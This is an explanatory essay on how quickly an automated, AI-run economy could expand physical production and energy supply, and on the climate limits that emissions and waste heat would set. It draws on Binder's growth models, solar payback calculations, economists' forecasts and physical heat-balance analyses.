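American buyers wait about two and a half years for a large transformer, in an economy where people still do most of the work. If robots could mine the copper, wind the transformer and build the factory that makes more of them, the wait could be much shorter. Altman's case for abundant energy depends on this. Several researchers have estimated how fast such an economy could grow, with results ranging from doubling every year or two with present methods to doubling every few weeks with solar panels designed for quick construction. Economists mostly forecast growth of 2 or 3% a year.

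### The stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how explosive growth in physical production could follow an intelligence explosion. They expect this growth to start later and be slower than the intelligence explosion. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to make millions of robots.

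At first, people would do the manual work while AI directed them. A builder might wear a phone with a camera so that an AI could watch the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that bringing workers closer to the standard of the best would double output, running every firm like the best ones would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. They round the combined twelvefold increase down to ten. This estimate counts only labour. Building ten times as many houses would also take about ten times as much cement, and more kilns to make it.

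Next, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. The world's robot population last doubled in six years, but Davidson and Hadshar think the early doublings would take about a year. One of their estimates starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that time. Growth would then speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

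The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of molecules. One estimate of how fast such machines could multiply is based on small organisms, which reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests doubling times of days or weeks. These animals show that matter can copy itself that quickly, but they don't have to build infrastructure such as a power grid, as a growing energy supply would require.

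### The Von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses industrial statistics instead of animals in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as how much steel carmakers buy for each dollar of cars they make. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it put everything it produced into expanding. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out the method.

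Suppose an economy makes only machines, and $100 of machines produce $70 of new ones a year after supplying their own materials. If $9 of those replace worn-out machines, the stock grows by $61. That is a growth rate of 0.61 a year, so the stock doubles in 0.693/0.61 years, or about 14 months.

For hundreds of industries the same sum becomes an equation between lists of numbers. Let x be the yearly output of every industry. Industries use up part of it, Ax, as materials and fuel, and another part, Dx, to replace what wears out. Growing at rate g takes a further gKx of new equipment and buildings, where K is the capital that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. If people consume nothing, these three uses account for everything:

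x = Ax + Dx + gKx

One mix of industries grows faster than any other, and its growth rate, g, is the Von Neumann rate. Metals and construction make up a large share of this mix, and machinery makes up 17% of its output, compared with 1% of US output.

With the 2017 tables, free labour and present working hours, Binder gets 0.61 a year. Staffing every factory day and night, as in wartime, raises the rate to 0.85. He then makes the assumptions more realistic one at a time:

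| Assumption added | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories staffed day and night | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Industry has to build the robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Ores get poorer and costlier power replaces fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

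Robots make little difference in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time would rise to 18 months. Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not matter significantly, which understates his own result.

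The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to change, but only to ones people have already used. Robots need no offices or canteens. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers but fewer machines per tonne of steel than a modern one, so cheap robot labour could make the old design attractive again. Factories could also use flimsier equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

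Construction delays matter more at these speeds. If an economy would grow at rate a without delays, and new plants take L years to start operating, its actual growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gL). With a six-month delay, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 1.0 per year grows at only 0.70. Doubling a to 2.0 raises actual growth to only 1.13.

Binder assumes that AI removes all the time spent on permits and that construction is as fast as in the fastest known projects. He also leaves out the order backlogs for transformers and turbines, because he reasons that a backlog measures the length of the queue rather than the time needed to build the machine. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has been booming for years and has built more transformer factories, but much less so for the first few years of a boom.

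### The first doubling of energy production

Today's economy has too many shops and offices, and too few makers of machine tools, to grow at these rates straight away. In the second part of his series, Binder estimates how long the change would take. He begins with a simple case in which investors put a share s of the economy's output into an automated sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If each dollar of yearly output needs k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after a time

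T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

The logarithm means the share invested has only a modest effect. Investing 13% of US output, about what the country now spends on physical capital, gives a doubling in roughly five years, compared with about twelve years for investing 0.1%.

His fuller model covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption from falling below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country now makes little of them compared with what the boom would need. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries, because it is already large and power stations take a lot of capital. With half of all output reinvested and a construction delay of half a year, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With 30% reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

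The four years begin only when machines can do essentially every job. If that happened in 2033, the median Metaculus date for AGI, US energy production would double around 2037 and again around 2040. Even these dates are optimistic, because the Metaculus test requires much less of AI than Binder's model does.

The model also uses the production methods of 2017, so much of the new energy would come from fossil fuels. A country that doubled its energy supply using only clean sources could in principle shut down all its fossil fuel plants, but it would then have no extra energy for growth, and the second doubling would come later.

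### Energy payback time as a limit on growth

Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. This limits how fast an energy system can grow from its own output:

1. Suppose the system produces P joules a year and its payback time is τ years. Each extra joule of yearly output then costs τ joules to build.
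2. If all P joules go into construction, they add P/τ to yearly output every year.
3. The growth rate is therefore at most (P/τ)/P, or 1/τ.

A solar industry growing at rate g uses a fraction gτ of its energy output to build new panels, where τ is the time a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. World solar output is growing by about 30% a year and τ is about a year for present panels, so the equivalent of roughly a quarter of that output already goes into new panels.

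For an automated US economy that runs on today's solar technology, Binder calculates a payback time of 1.57 years. This limits the growth rate of energy supply to 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year. The whole economy can grow at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, which would double it in about 17 months, because it also has to build the mines, steelworks and panel factories.

Fossil power grows faster because it requires building only wells and power stations; the energy in the fuel is already in the ground. Binder's payback times are about a month for today's mostly fossil electricity system and six weeks for oil and gas extraction. In that economy, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

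### A solar grid that lasts one year

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there so that they can survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, that durability would be mostly wasted, because this year's panels would soon be a tiny part of the total. The fourth part of Binder's series describes a solar power system that has to last only one year and reproduces as fast as possible.

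His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine unrolls over the ground and staples down. Two very thin layers of perovskite absorb the light. The film's embodied energy, the total needed to make it from raw materials, is about 4.1 megajoules per square metre. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film converts a quarter of that to electricity, and dust, heat and other losses reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. That is about 3.5 megajoules a day, so the film generates as much energy as it took to make in little more than a day.

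The rest of the grid takes longer. A system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres has a payback time of 10.4 days, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the cables, converters, wires and towers. The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and rust the iron when they discharge, so their main ingredient costs almost nothing.

Better chemistry could cut this design's energy payback time from 10.4 days to 3.4 at best, if industry could make every material at its chemical minimum. Chemists calculate these minimums from the Gibbs free energy, which measures the least work a chemical change requires. Separating iron from its ore, for example, takes at least about 7 megajoules per kilogram of iron. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice their minimums. A design that used less material might pay back its energy in less than 3.4 days.

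Factories take energy to build too, and fast growth makes this cost heavier. A smelter that runs for 30 years spreads its embodied energy over 30 years of metal. In an economy growing at rate g, the average machine has existed for only 1/g, so each tonne of metal bears a larger share. Binder adds up 36 processes for the 1,000-kilometre system and gets a payback time, in days, of

τ = 10.4 + 154g

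where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most 1/τ, the limit is where 154g² + 10.4g = 1. This gives g = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

Building factories and processing materials lengthens this to 16 days. Binder tries four versions of the system, with and without storage and long power lines. Their doubling times stay between about ten days and a month, even if materials wait twelve days at every step of the supply chain. Some delays would remain however good the robots were, because a solar field finished at sunset, for example, produces nothing until morning.

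Much of this relies on technology that nobody has deployed at scale. Laboratories have made double-layer perovskite cells with an efficiency of 28%, but large films would have to survive a year of sun and rain. One catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The plan also needs many robots that can mine, build and repair. No one has built a prototype of the system. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design it and to estimate what its factories would contain.

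Even if everything took three times as much energy to make, however, the same equation would still give a doubling time of about a month. The assumption that the rest of the economy could keep up is riskier. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains.

### Materials and land

Supplying 18 terawatts, a little less than the world uses now, would take at least 450,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Sweden. Binder compares the materials this would need with known reserves, the deposits that companies can mine profitably today.

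Caesium and iodine, which are used in the perovskite layers, would run short first. Binder puts the limit around 100 terawatts, although the reserves in his table would run out at 60 or 70. With one doubling a month, the system would grow from 18 to 100 terawatts in under three months. Neither shortage would necessarily stop the build-out, because seawater contains far more iodine, at a higher price, and other perovskites contain no caesium, but changing the perovskite's composition would take time.

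Copper would last much longer. Known reserves contain enough for about 1,100 terawatts, and the heat from using that much energy would itself be a problem. Binder expects copper to become a constraint only after panels cover most of the world's land, but that assumes miners can find and extract several times today's reserves. Aluminium, which is much more abundant, could replace copper in most wiring.

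Land is harder to replace than caesium, and a shortage of it has held back growth before. *Explosive Growth from Substitution* describes a 2025 study by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, which attributes much of Britain's growth in the Industrial Revolution to the economy's declining dependence on land. Coal helped reduce that dependence because a mine takes up far less space than the woodland needed to supply the same heat. Solar power would make energy depend on land again, though much less than firewood did. Binder's film yields 40 watts per square metre, compared with well under one for a managed forest.

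Even so, someone already owns or uses most of the land near cities. Deserts have more room, but using them requires long power lines, which account for most of the system's embodied energy.

### Fossil fuels in an industrial explosion

With roughly today's technology, an automated economy could grow faster by burning fossil fuels than by using nuclear or solar power. In the first part of his series, Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.79 a year with fossil fuels, 0.50 with nuclear power alone and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not last the night, so 0.45 is probably too high. If two countries started with equal output and one grew at the fossil rate and the other at the solar rate, the first would have nearly twice the other's output after two years, which would give a government in an arms race a strong reason to burn fossil fuels.

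The effect on emissions could be large. Suppose world energy use doubled in four years and again in the next two, roughly as in Binder's model of the United States, with the same mix of fuels as today. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions, now about 38 billion tonnes a year, would total around 220 billion tonnes over the first four years and the same amount over the next two. The six-year total would be about 440 billion tonnes, compared with about 230 billion if emissions stayed at the 2026 rate.

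This is close to a worst case, since renewables already supply nearly all growth in electricity generation. Oil would also run short. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. Coal, the dirtiest fossil fuel, has no comparable limit.

The short-lived solar grid would remove much of the temptation to burn fossil fuels, because its payback time of 10.4 days is shorter than that of today's fossil power. The danger would therefore be greatest after robots could run an economy but before anyone could make such panels in bulk. A carbon price would matter most in those years, but it would also slow growth the most, so governments would find it hardest to keep one then.

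### Chips, customers and governments

In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States doubts that AI would speed up chip production much. Even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and had capable humanoid robots, he guesses that advanced chip capacity would grow by 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. Chip factories already run almost automatically, except for repairs. The machines that print the finest patterns come from one company, ASML, and each weighs 180 tonnes and takes months to assemble. A silicon wafer can then spend months passing through the factory. The engineer knows these delays from his own work.

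Whether chip supply would limit growth depends on how much computing power each robot needs. By Binder's figures, a server with eight AI chips could control about 30 robots. The 20 million robots that his model reaches around the fourth year would then need about 5 million chips, and Nvidia already sells several million a year. But estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range over a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing power as Binder's central figure, 20 million robots would require 500 million chips, and chip production would limit how fast the rest of the economy could grow.

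Factories also need customers. Binder says that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every year would meet that demand in under four years. Growth beyond that would depend on governments and companies wanting more weapons, computers or influence. Binder expects their rivalry to keep investment high. He may be right, but they would have little reason to put clean energy first.

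Regulation could also slow the boom. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and that if the United States refused them, China would gain a far larger industrial base. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, covers why such restraint would be unstable. If Binder is right, some country would probably allow an industrial explosion, but that wouldn't be enough to clean up the world's energy. Solar farms there wouldn't close coal plants in a restrictive country, though cheap exported panels might help. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

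### Why economists expect slower growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists from October 2025 to February 2026. Their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year, and at that rate the economy would double in 28 years. The forecast is only slightly above the 2.0% that, according to the paper's abstract, agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7.

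Binder attributes the gap to different assumptions about whether full automation will happen. He argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly predicting that it won't, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. His model requires the automation of mining, construction and manufacturing, but not of childcare or singing.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) explain why partial automation might achieve much less. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning every task is necessary and the scarcest one limits total output. If robots could install a thousand solar farms a week but each needed approval from a human inspector who could approve only ten, the grid would gain ten a week. When Jones and Tonetti project historical patterns of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer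 industry has, their model produces explosive growth, but not until around 2060. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If machines did 19 tasks out of 20, all the workers could take up the twentieth, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. The arithmetic is right, and workers in Jones and Tonetti's model can also move between tasks. Growth in that model is slower because machines take over tasks gradually. Binder's calculation starts when that process is nearly complete, so it doesn't show how long the process will take.

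But the survey suggests that economists also disagree about how much automation would speed up growth. They considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do every job in an autonomous factory. They gave it a 14% chance. Even then, their median growth forecast was 3.5% a year, and their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. At 7%, the economy would still take about ten years to double. Their reasons for not expecting faster growth included the years it takes to build power plants and factories, the slow spread of earlier inventions, ageing populations and political conflict. Some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

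Binder's model includes construction delays, but growth still stays far above 3.5%. The economists may therefore be underestimating how fast robots could multiply once they existed. But Binder also assumes that owners would reinvest on a huge scale and that governments would let them, and the historical evidence favors the economists on those points.

The two sets of numbers also measure different things, since Binder counts physical output while economic growth figures weight each product by its price. If robots made solar panels a hundred times cheaper, a huge increase in panels could add little to measured growth, even though each panel could still replace as much coal as before.

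## How much energy can be used on Earth before waste heat warms the planet?

If energy use doubled every year, the heat it released would soon become a climate problem, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. Today this waste heat is too small to matter globally. It would have to grow about 25-fold to reach one watt per square metre. That would take roughly 150 years at the historical growth rate, or about five years if it doubled annually.

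### Earth's heat balance

Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, this comes to 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30% of it, and the planet absorbs the other 238 watts.

Earth loses this energy by radiating it to space as infrared light. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface at T kelvins radiates up to σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting σT⁴ equal to 238 watts per square metre gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is about 33 °C warmer than that because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared light it emits and radiate part of that energy back down.

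Any heat that people release adds to the absorbed sunlight, and the planet warms until it radiates the total. The world's energy use of 20 terawatts, spread over Earth's 510 trillion square metres, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) gives the same figure and compares it with the 2.7 watts per square metre of heating from greenhouse gases that people have added to the air, which is nearly 70 times as large.

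A coal plant's carbon dioxide warms the planet far more than its waste heat does. Waste heat stops when people stop using energy, but carbon dioxide stays in the air and keeps trapping heat for centuries. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2015 that the carbon dioxide from burning a fuel traps more heat within two months than the burning released, and eventually traps more than 100,000 times as much.

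### From watts to degrees

The heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so warming by about 0.25% makes Earth radiate 1% more. Waste heat of 1 watt per square metre would add 0.42% to the 238 watts per square metre that Earth absorbs from the Sun. The average surface temperature of 288 K would therefore rise by about 0.1%, or 0.3 °C.

The real warming would be larger because warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. If Earth responds to waste heat in the same way, one watt per square metre would cause about 0.8 °C of warming, and today's waste heat would cause about 0.03 °C.

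Waste heat is unevenly spread, so some regions would warm noticeably much earlier than others. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula on a forecast of 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre over the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. They calculated 0.36 °C of warming, somewhat less than the 0.44–0.54 °C in detailed climate simulations. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts of 0.4–0.9 °C of continental warming by 2100. Waste heat can be far more concentrated at single sites. A one-gigawatt data centre covering four square kilometres would release 250 watts per square metre, more than most places receive from the Sun on average.

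### Why the source of the energy matters

Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds about three joules of heat for every joule of electricity it delivers, since the electricity becomes heat too.

Fusion plants would also release waste heat, which would limit their use long before fuel did. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold 15.8 trillion exajoules of energy in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn. At today's rate of energy use, that would last 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the deuterium would last about 680 years, but they calculate that the planet's surface would reach 100 °C in half that time.

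Wind and hydroelectric power add almost no heat, because friction would have turned the energy of the wind and rivers into heat anyway. Solar power mostly moves heat, since sunlight that would have warmed the ground becomes electricity and releases its heat where the electricity is used. But panels are usually darker than the ground beneath them, so the planet absorbs more sunlight.

How much heat solar panels add depends on the site. If a desert receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 35% of it, panels that reflect only 10% absorb an extra 50 watts. At 20% efficiency they produce 40 watts of electricity, so each joule of electricity adds about 1.25 joules of heat to the planet, less than half as much as nuclear power. On grassland that reflects 20%, each joule adds only half a joule. Balbi and Lingam give a lower figure of about 0.3 joules, but they assume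 perfectly efficient panels and describe the figure as a minimum.

Gregory Nemet calculated in 2009 that solar panels prevent about 30 times as much warming by replacing fossil fuels as they cause by darkening the ground, so this effect is no reason to avoid solar power today. It would matter only to a civilisation that covered much of the planet with panels. Covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm the surface by about 27 °C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would add heat just as fusion does, because most of that light would otherwise have missed Earth.

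### How long could energy use keep growing?

The physicist Tom Murphy argues that growth in energy use has to end within a few centuries. He first made the case in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, and later in a journal article, *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022). The article assumes growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. Murphy adds the resulting heat to the sunlight in the Stefan-Boltzmann equation and finds that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. At the same growth rate, people would use the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years.

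Murphy offers the calculation only to show that growth in energy use cannot continue indefinitely. He does not expect waste heat to warm the planet this much, because he thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

Earth would become uninhabitable well before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds: a 6 °C rise, which might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and a 42 °C rise, at which the planet would start losing its water to space. They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1% a year would make its planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which for humanity was around 1800. Their equation gives about 970 years for the 6 °C rise and nearly 1,200 for the 42 °C rise. Because energy use has grown faster than 1% a year since 1800, the 6 °C rise is about 630 years away from today's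 level at 1% growth, or 290 years at the historical rate of 2.14%.

A runaway greenhouse effect might come sooner than Murphy's date. As the oceans warm, they release more water vapour, and past a certain point the vapour traps heat faster than the planet can shed it. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that in climate models, this point comes at 10% to 21% more sunlight than today. The lower figure corresponds to about 24 watts per square metre of waste heat, the value in the last row of this table. The table assumes all the energy comes from sources that add heat, such as fusion.

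| Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Energy use (terawatts) | Likely effect | Years at 2.14% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years with annual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | About 0.8 °C of warming | 150 | 22 | 5 |
| 10 | 5,100 | Roughly 8 °C of warming | 260 | 37 | 8 |
| 24 | 12,000 | Possible runaway greenhouse effect | 300 | 43 | 9 |

With exponential growth, errors in the physics have little effect on these dates. If the threshold for a runaway greenhouse effect were twice as high, people would reach it only one doubling time later.

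The assumption of exponential growth matters much more. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) shows that a straight line rising by 0.244 terawatts a year fits the world's energy use from 1965 to 2024 as well as 2% exponential growth does. If energy use continued along that line, waste heat would reach one watt per square metre in about 2,000 years, instead of 150 with exponential growth. Sixty years of data are not enough to tell which extrapolation is better, and energy use in an industrial explosion would follow neither.

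### What if energy use grew as fast as data centres?

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use would have to rise about 22,000-fold to heat the Earth's surface to 100 °C. Since 22,000 is close to e¹⁰, the time needed is about 10 divided by the annual growth rate. That is 333 years at 3% growth and 67 years at the 15% they suggest for AI-driven demand.

The 67-year estimate leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it starts from a surface temperature of −18 °C. Starting from the real surface temperature shortens it to about 62 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, makes the more important point that 67 years is an upper bound, because people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C.

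The 15% figure is the weak part of the argument. It is the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, but Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses, starting immediately. Data centres use less than 0.3% of that energy. If only their use grew at 15%, it would take about 106 years to reach the same level, an eight-million-fold increase.

Data centres may well keep growing at this pace until 2030, but they are much less likely to do so for a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list things that could slow the growth, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and running out of human-written text for training, which they say could happen by 2032. They still conclude that building solar collectors in space is the obvious next step if growth continues. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which could profit from such a move, but this doesn't affect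 the arithmetic.

### The claim of a 6.5-year deadline

William Zhu and Lei Zhu give a much earlier date. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that heat from human activity will breach a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years, and that AI could bring the date forward. They reason as follows:

1. The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming.
2. Warming the planet by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, most of which goes into the oceans. The remaining 0.3 °C therefore takes about 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
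3. Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates, is 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.
4. Dividing the second step's total by the yearly imbalance gives 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, and 6.5 years is a reasonable rough estimate of how long it will take warming to pass 1.5 °C. But Zhu and Zhu's next equation wrongly sets Earth's entire energy imbalance equal to human waste heat plus AI's waste heat, minus whatever AI saves. People release only about 6 × 10²⁰ joules of waste heat a year, and greenhouse gases cause nearly all of the imbalance.

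Zhu and Zhu partly acknowledge this. In Part II they call carbon emissions the main driver and AI's heat a minor factor, though their equation has no term for greenhouse gases. In a third paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), they put direct waste heat at one thirty-sixth of the imbalance. At that rate, waste heat alone would take about 240 years to supply the 1.42 × 10²³ joules, even if none of it escaped to space.

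AI's own share is far smaller. The 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 equal about 1/12,500 of the yearly imbalance. If their electricity use doubled every year, the extra heat would shorten the 6.5-year wait by about four days. Zhu and Zhu suggest that runaway AI growth could shorten it to four or five years. That would require AI to use, on average, about 15 times as much energy as the whole world does now.

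If greenhouse gases cause 35/36 of the warming, the obvious response is to cut them. In the third paper, however, Zhu and Zhu conclude from the corrected figure that people should prepare self-sufficient communities that can survive the warming, because cutting waste heat would barely slow it.

### Can the economy grow without using more energy?

Murphy's limit applies to energy use, but people mostly care about what energy does for them. Abbot and Malani, a geophysicist and a law professor at the University of Chicago, separate the two with an identity in which growth in energy use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020, population grew 1.54% a year, income per person grew 1.73% and output per unit of energy grew 1.2%, so energy use grew 2.07% a year.

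If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would grow by 0.53% a year. Waste heat would then take about 600 years to reach one watt per square metre, and Abbot and Malani estimate that Earth would become uninhabitable in 1,500 to 2,000 years. If income per person also grew no faster than 1.2% a year, energy use would not need to grow.

The evidence for this partial decoupling is good. The energy needed per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year for decades. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), which argues that advanced civilisations may feel no pressure to use ever more energy, notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. Some of the fall in rich countries comes from importing goods they used to make, but that cannot explain the global improvement. Even so, the world's total energy use has kept rising because output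 has grown faster than efficiency.

Murphy doubts that the improvement can last. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. He accepts that trade in art or counselling can grow without using much energy, but he thinks prices would eventually stop this growth too. If energy and materials stayed fixed and began as half of the economy, tenfold growth each century would shrink their share to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and fuel would become almost free, and Murphy says one rich person could then buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

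This argument is less conclusive than the one about heat. Air is essential but free, because there is more of it than anyone needs. Energy could likewise stay cheap if supply were ample when growth stopped. But if energy were scarce, its owners could charge more as other people got richer, and Murphy's conclusion would follow.

Abbot and Malani also built a model in which inventions gradually raise productivity. In this model, waste heat makes Earth uninhabitable in under 100 years, in a few hundred years, or never, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The shortest time is hard to believe because the model keeps economic growth at its historical rate, so when inventions run short, people have to use huge amounts of energy to make up the difference. Growth would probably slow instead.

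A superintelligence might greatly improve efficiency, but it could also speed up growth. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, expects many resource limits to merge into a single limit on energy. With enough energy, an advanced economy could recover scattered metals from waste and make substitutes for scarce biological products, so limits on growth would loosen soon after a superintelligence appeared. But if growth then accelerated, the economy could quickly reach the energy limit, because waste heat would still restrict both fusion and solar power from space.

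Pueyo agrees that measured output could keep rising without more energy, for example through trade in online services, but he doubts that people would benefit. If automated firms trade mostly with one another while food production competes with machines for limited energy, food could become too expensive for many people, and a small share of an enormous economy might buy very little. His scenario assumes that firms pursue growth with few legal restraints, so it is more a warning about weak regulation than a forecast.

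### Moving industry and computing to space

Murphy's heat limit applies only to energy that people use on Earth. Abbot and Malani note that it would stop mattering if power generation and industry moved to space, even if people stayed on Earth. If energy use on Earth kept growing exponentially, even reflecting away all sunlight to offset the waste heat would delay the limit only slightly.

Computing is the easiest industry to move off Earth, because its product is information, which weighs nothing and takes little energy to send back. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX applied in 2026 for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

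A data centre in space has to radiate all its heat, because a vacuum carries none away by conduction. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a flat radiator at 60 °C emits about 700 watts per square metre from each side. A one-gigawatt data centre would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, and more if sunlight fell on them. The solar panels to power the data centre would cover about four times that area.

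*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), the first paper in its series, adds that a satellite has to keep enough heat off Earth to make up for its launch. The launch heat is modest. A very large rocket burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, which releases about 500 megajoules per kilogram lifted. If the satellite used 50 watts per kilogram, it would release that much heat in space within four months. Building the satellite also takes energy, so making up for both would take longer.

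Much of the world's energy use cannot move off Earth. People need warm homes, cooked food and transport where they live, and power beamed down from orbit becomes heat on the ground. Steel made on the Moon would have to be brought to Earth to build a bridge here. The fastest-growing uses of energy, especially computing, could therefore move to space, but the energy that people use on Earth would still have to level off.

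## Which climate limits are deadlines, and which changes cannot be undone?

Unless energy use grows explosively, waste heat will stay a minor problem for more than a century. Carbon dioxide is a problem now, and the warming it causes depends on the total amount people have ever emitted. At the present rate, that total will be high enough within four years to create an even chance of warming passing 1.5 °C. Most climate damage grows gradually, so nothing sudden is likely to happen at that temperature. But some damage has thresholds, and some would last for thousands of years even if later generations cooled the planet.

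### Why warming follows total emissions

Land and ocean absorbed 49% of the carbon dioxide that people emitted over the past decade, according to *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary of this year's Global Carbon Budget by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Much of the rest will stay in the air for centuries. A tonne emitted by a steam engine in 1900 therefore still warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted by a car in 2015.

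Warming rises almost in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions, partly because two effects happen to roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs most of the infrared light it can. But as total emissions grow, oceans and forests take up a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

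*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45 °C of warming. People have emitted around 2,700 billion tonnes since 1850, which gives about 1.2 °C. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to this warming, while particles that reflect sunlight, mostly from burning fuel that contains sulphur, offset part of it.

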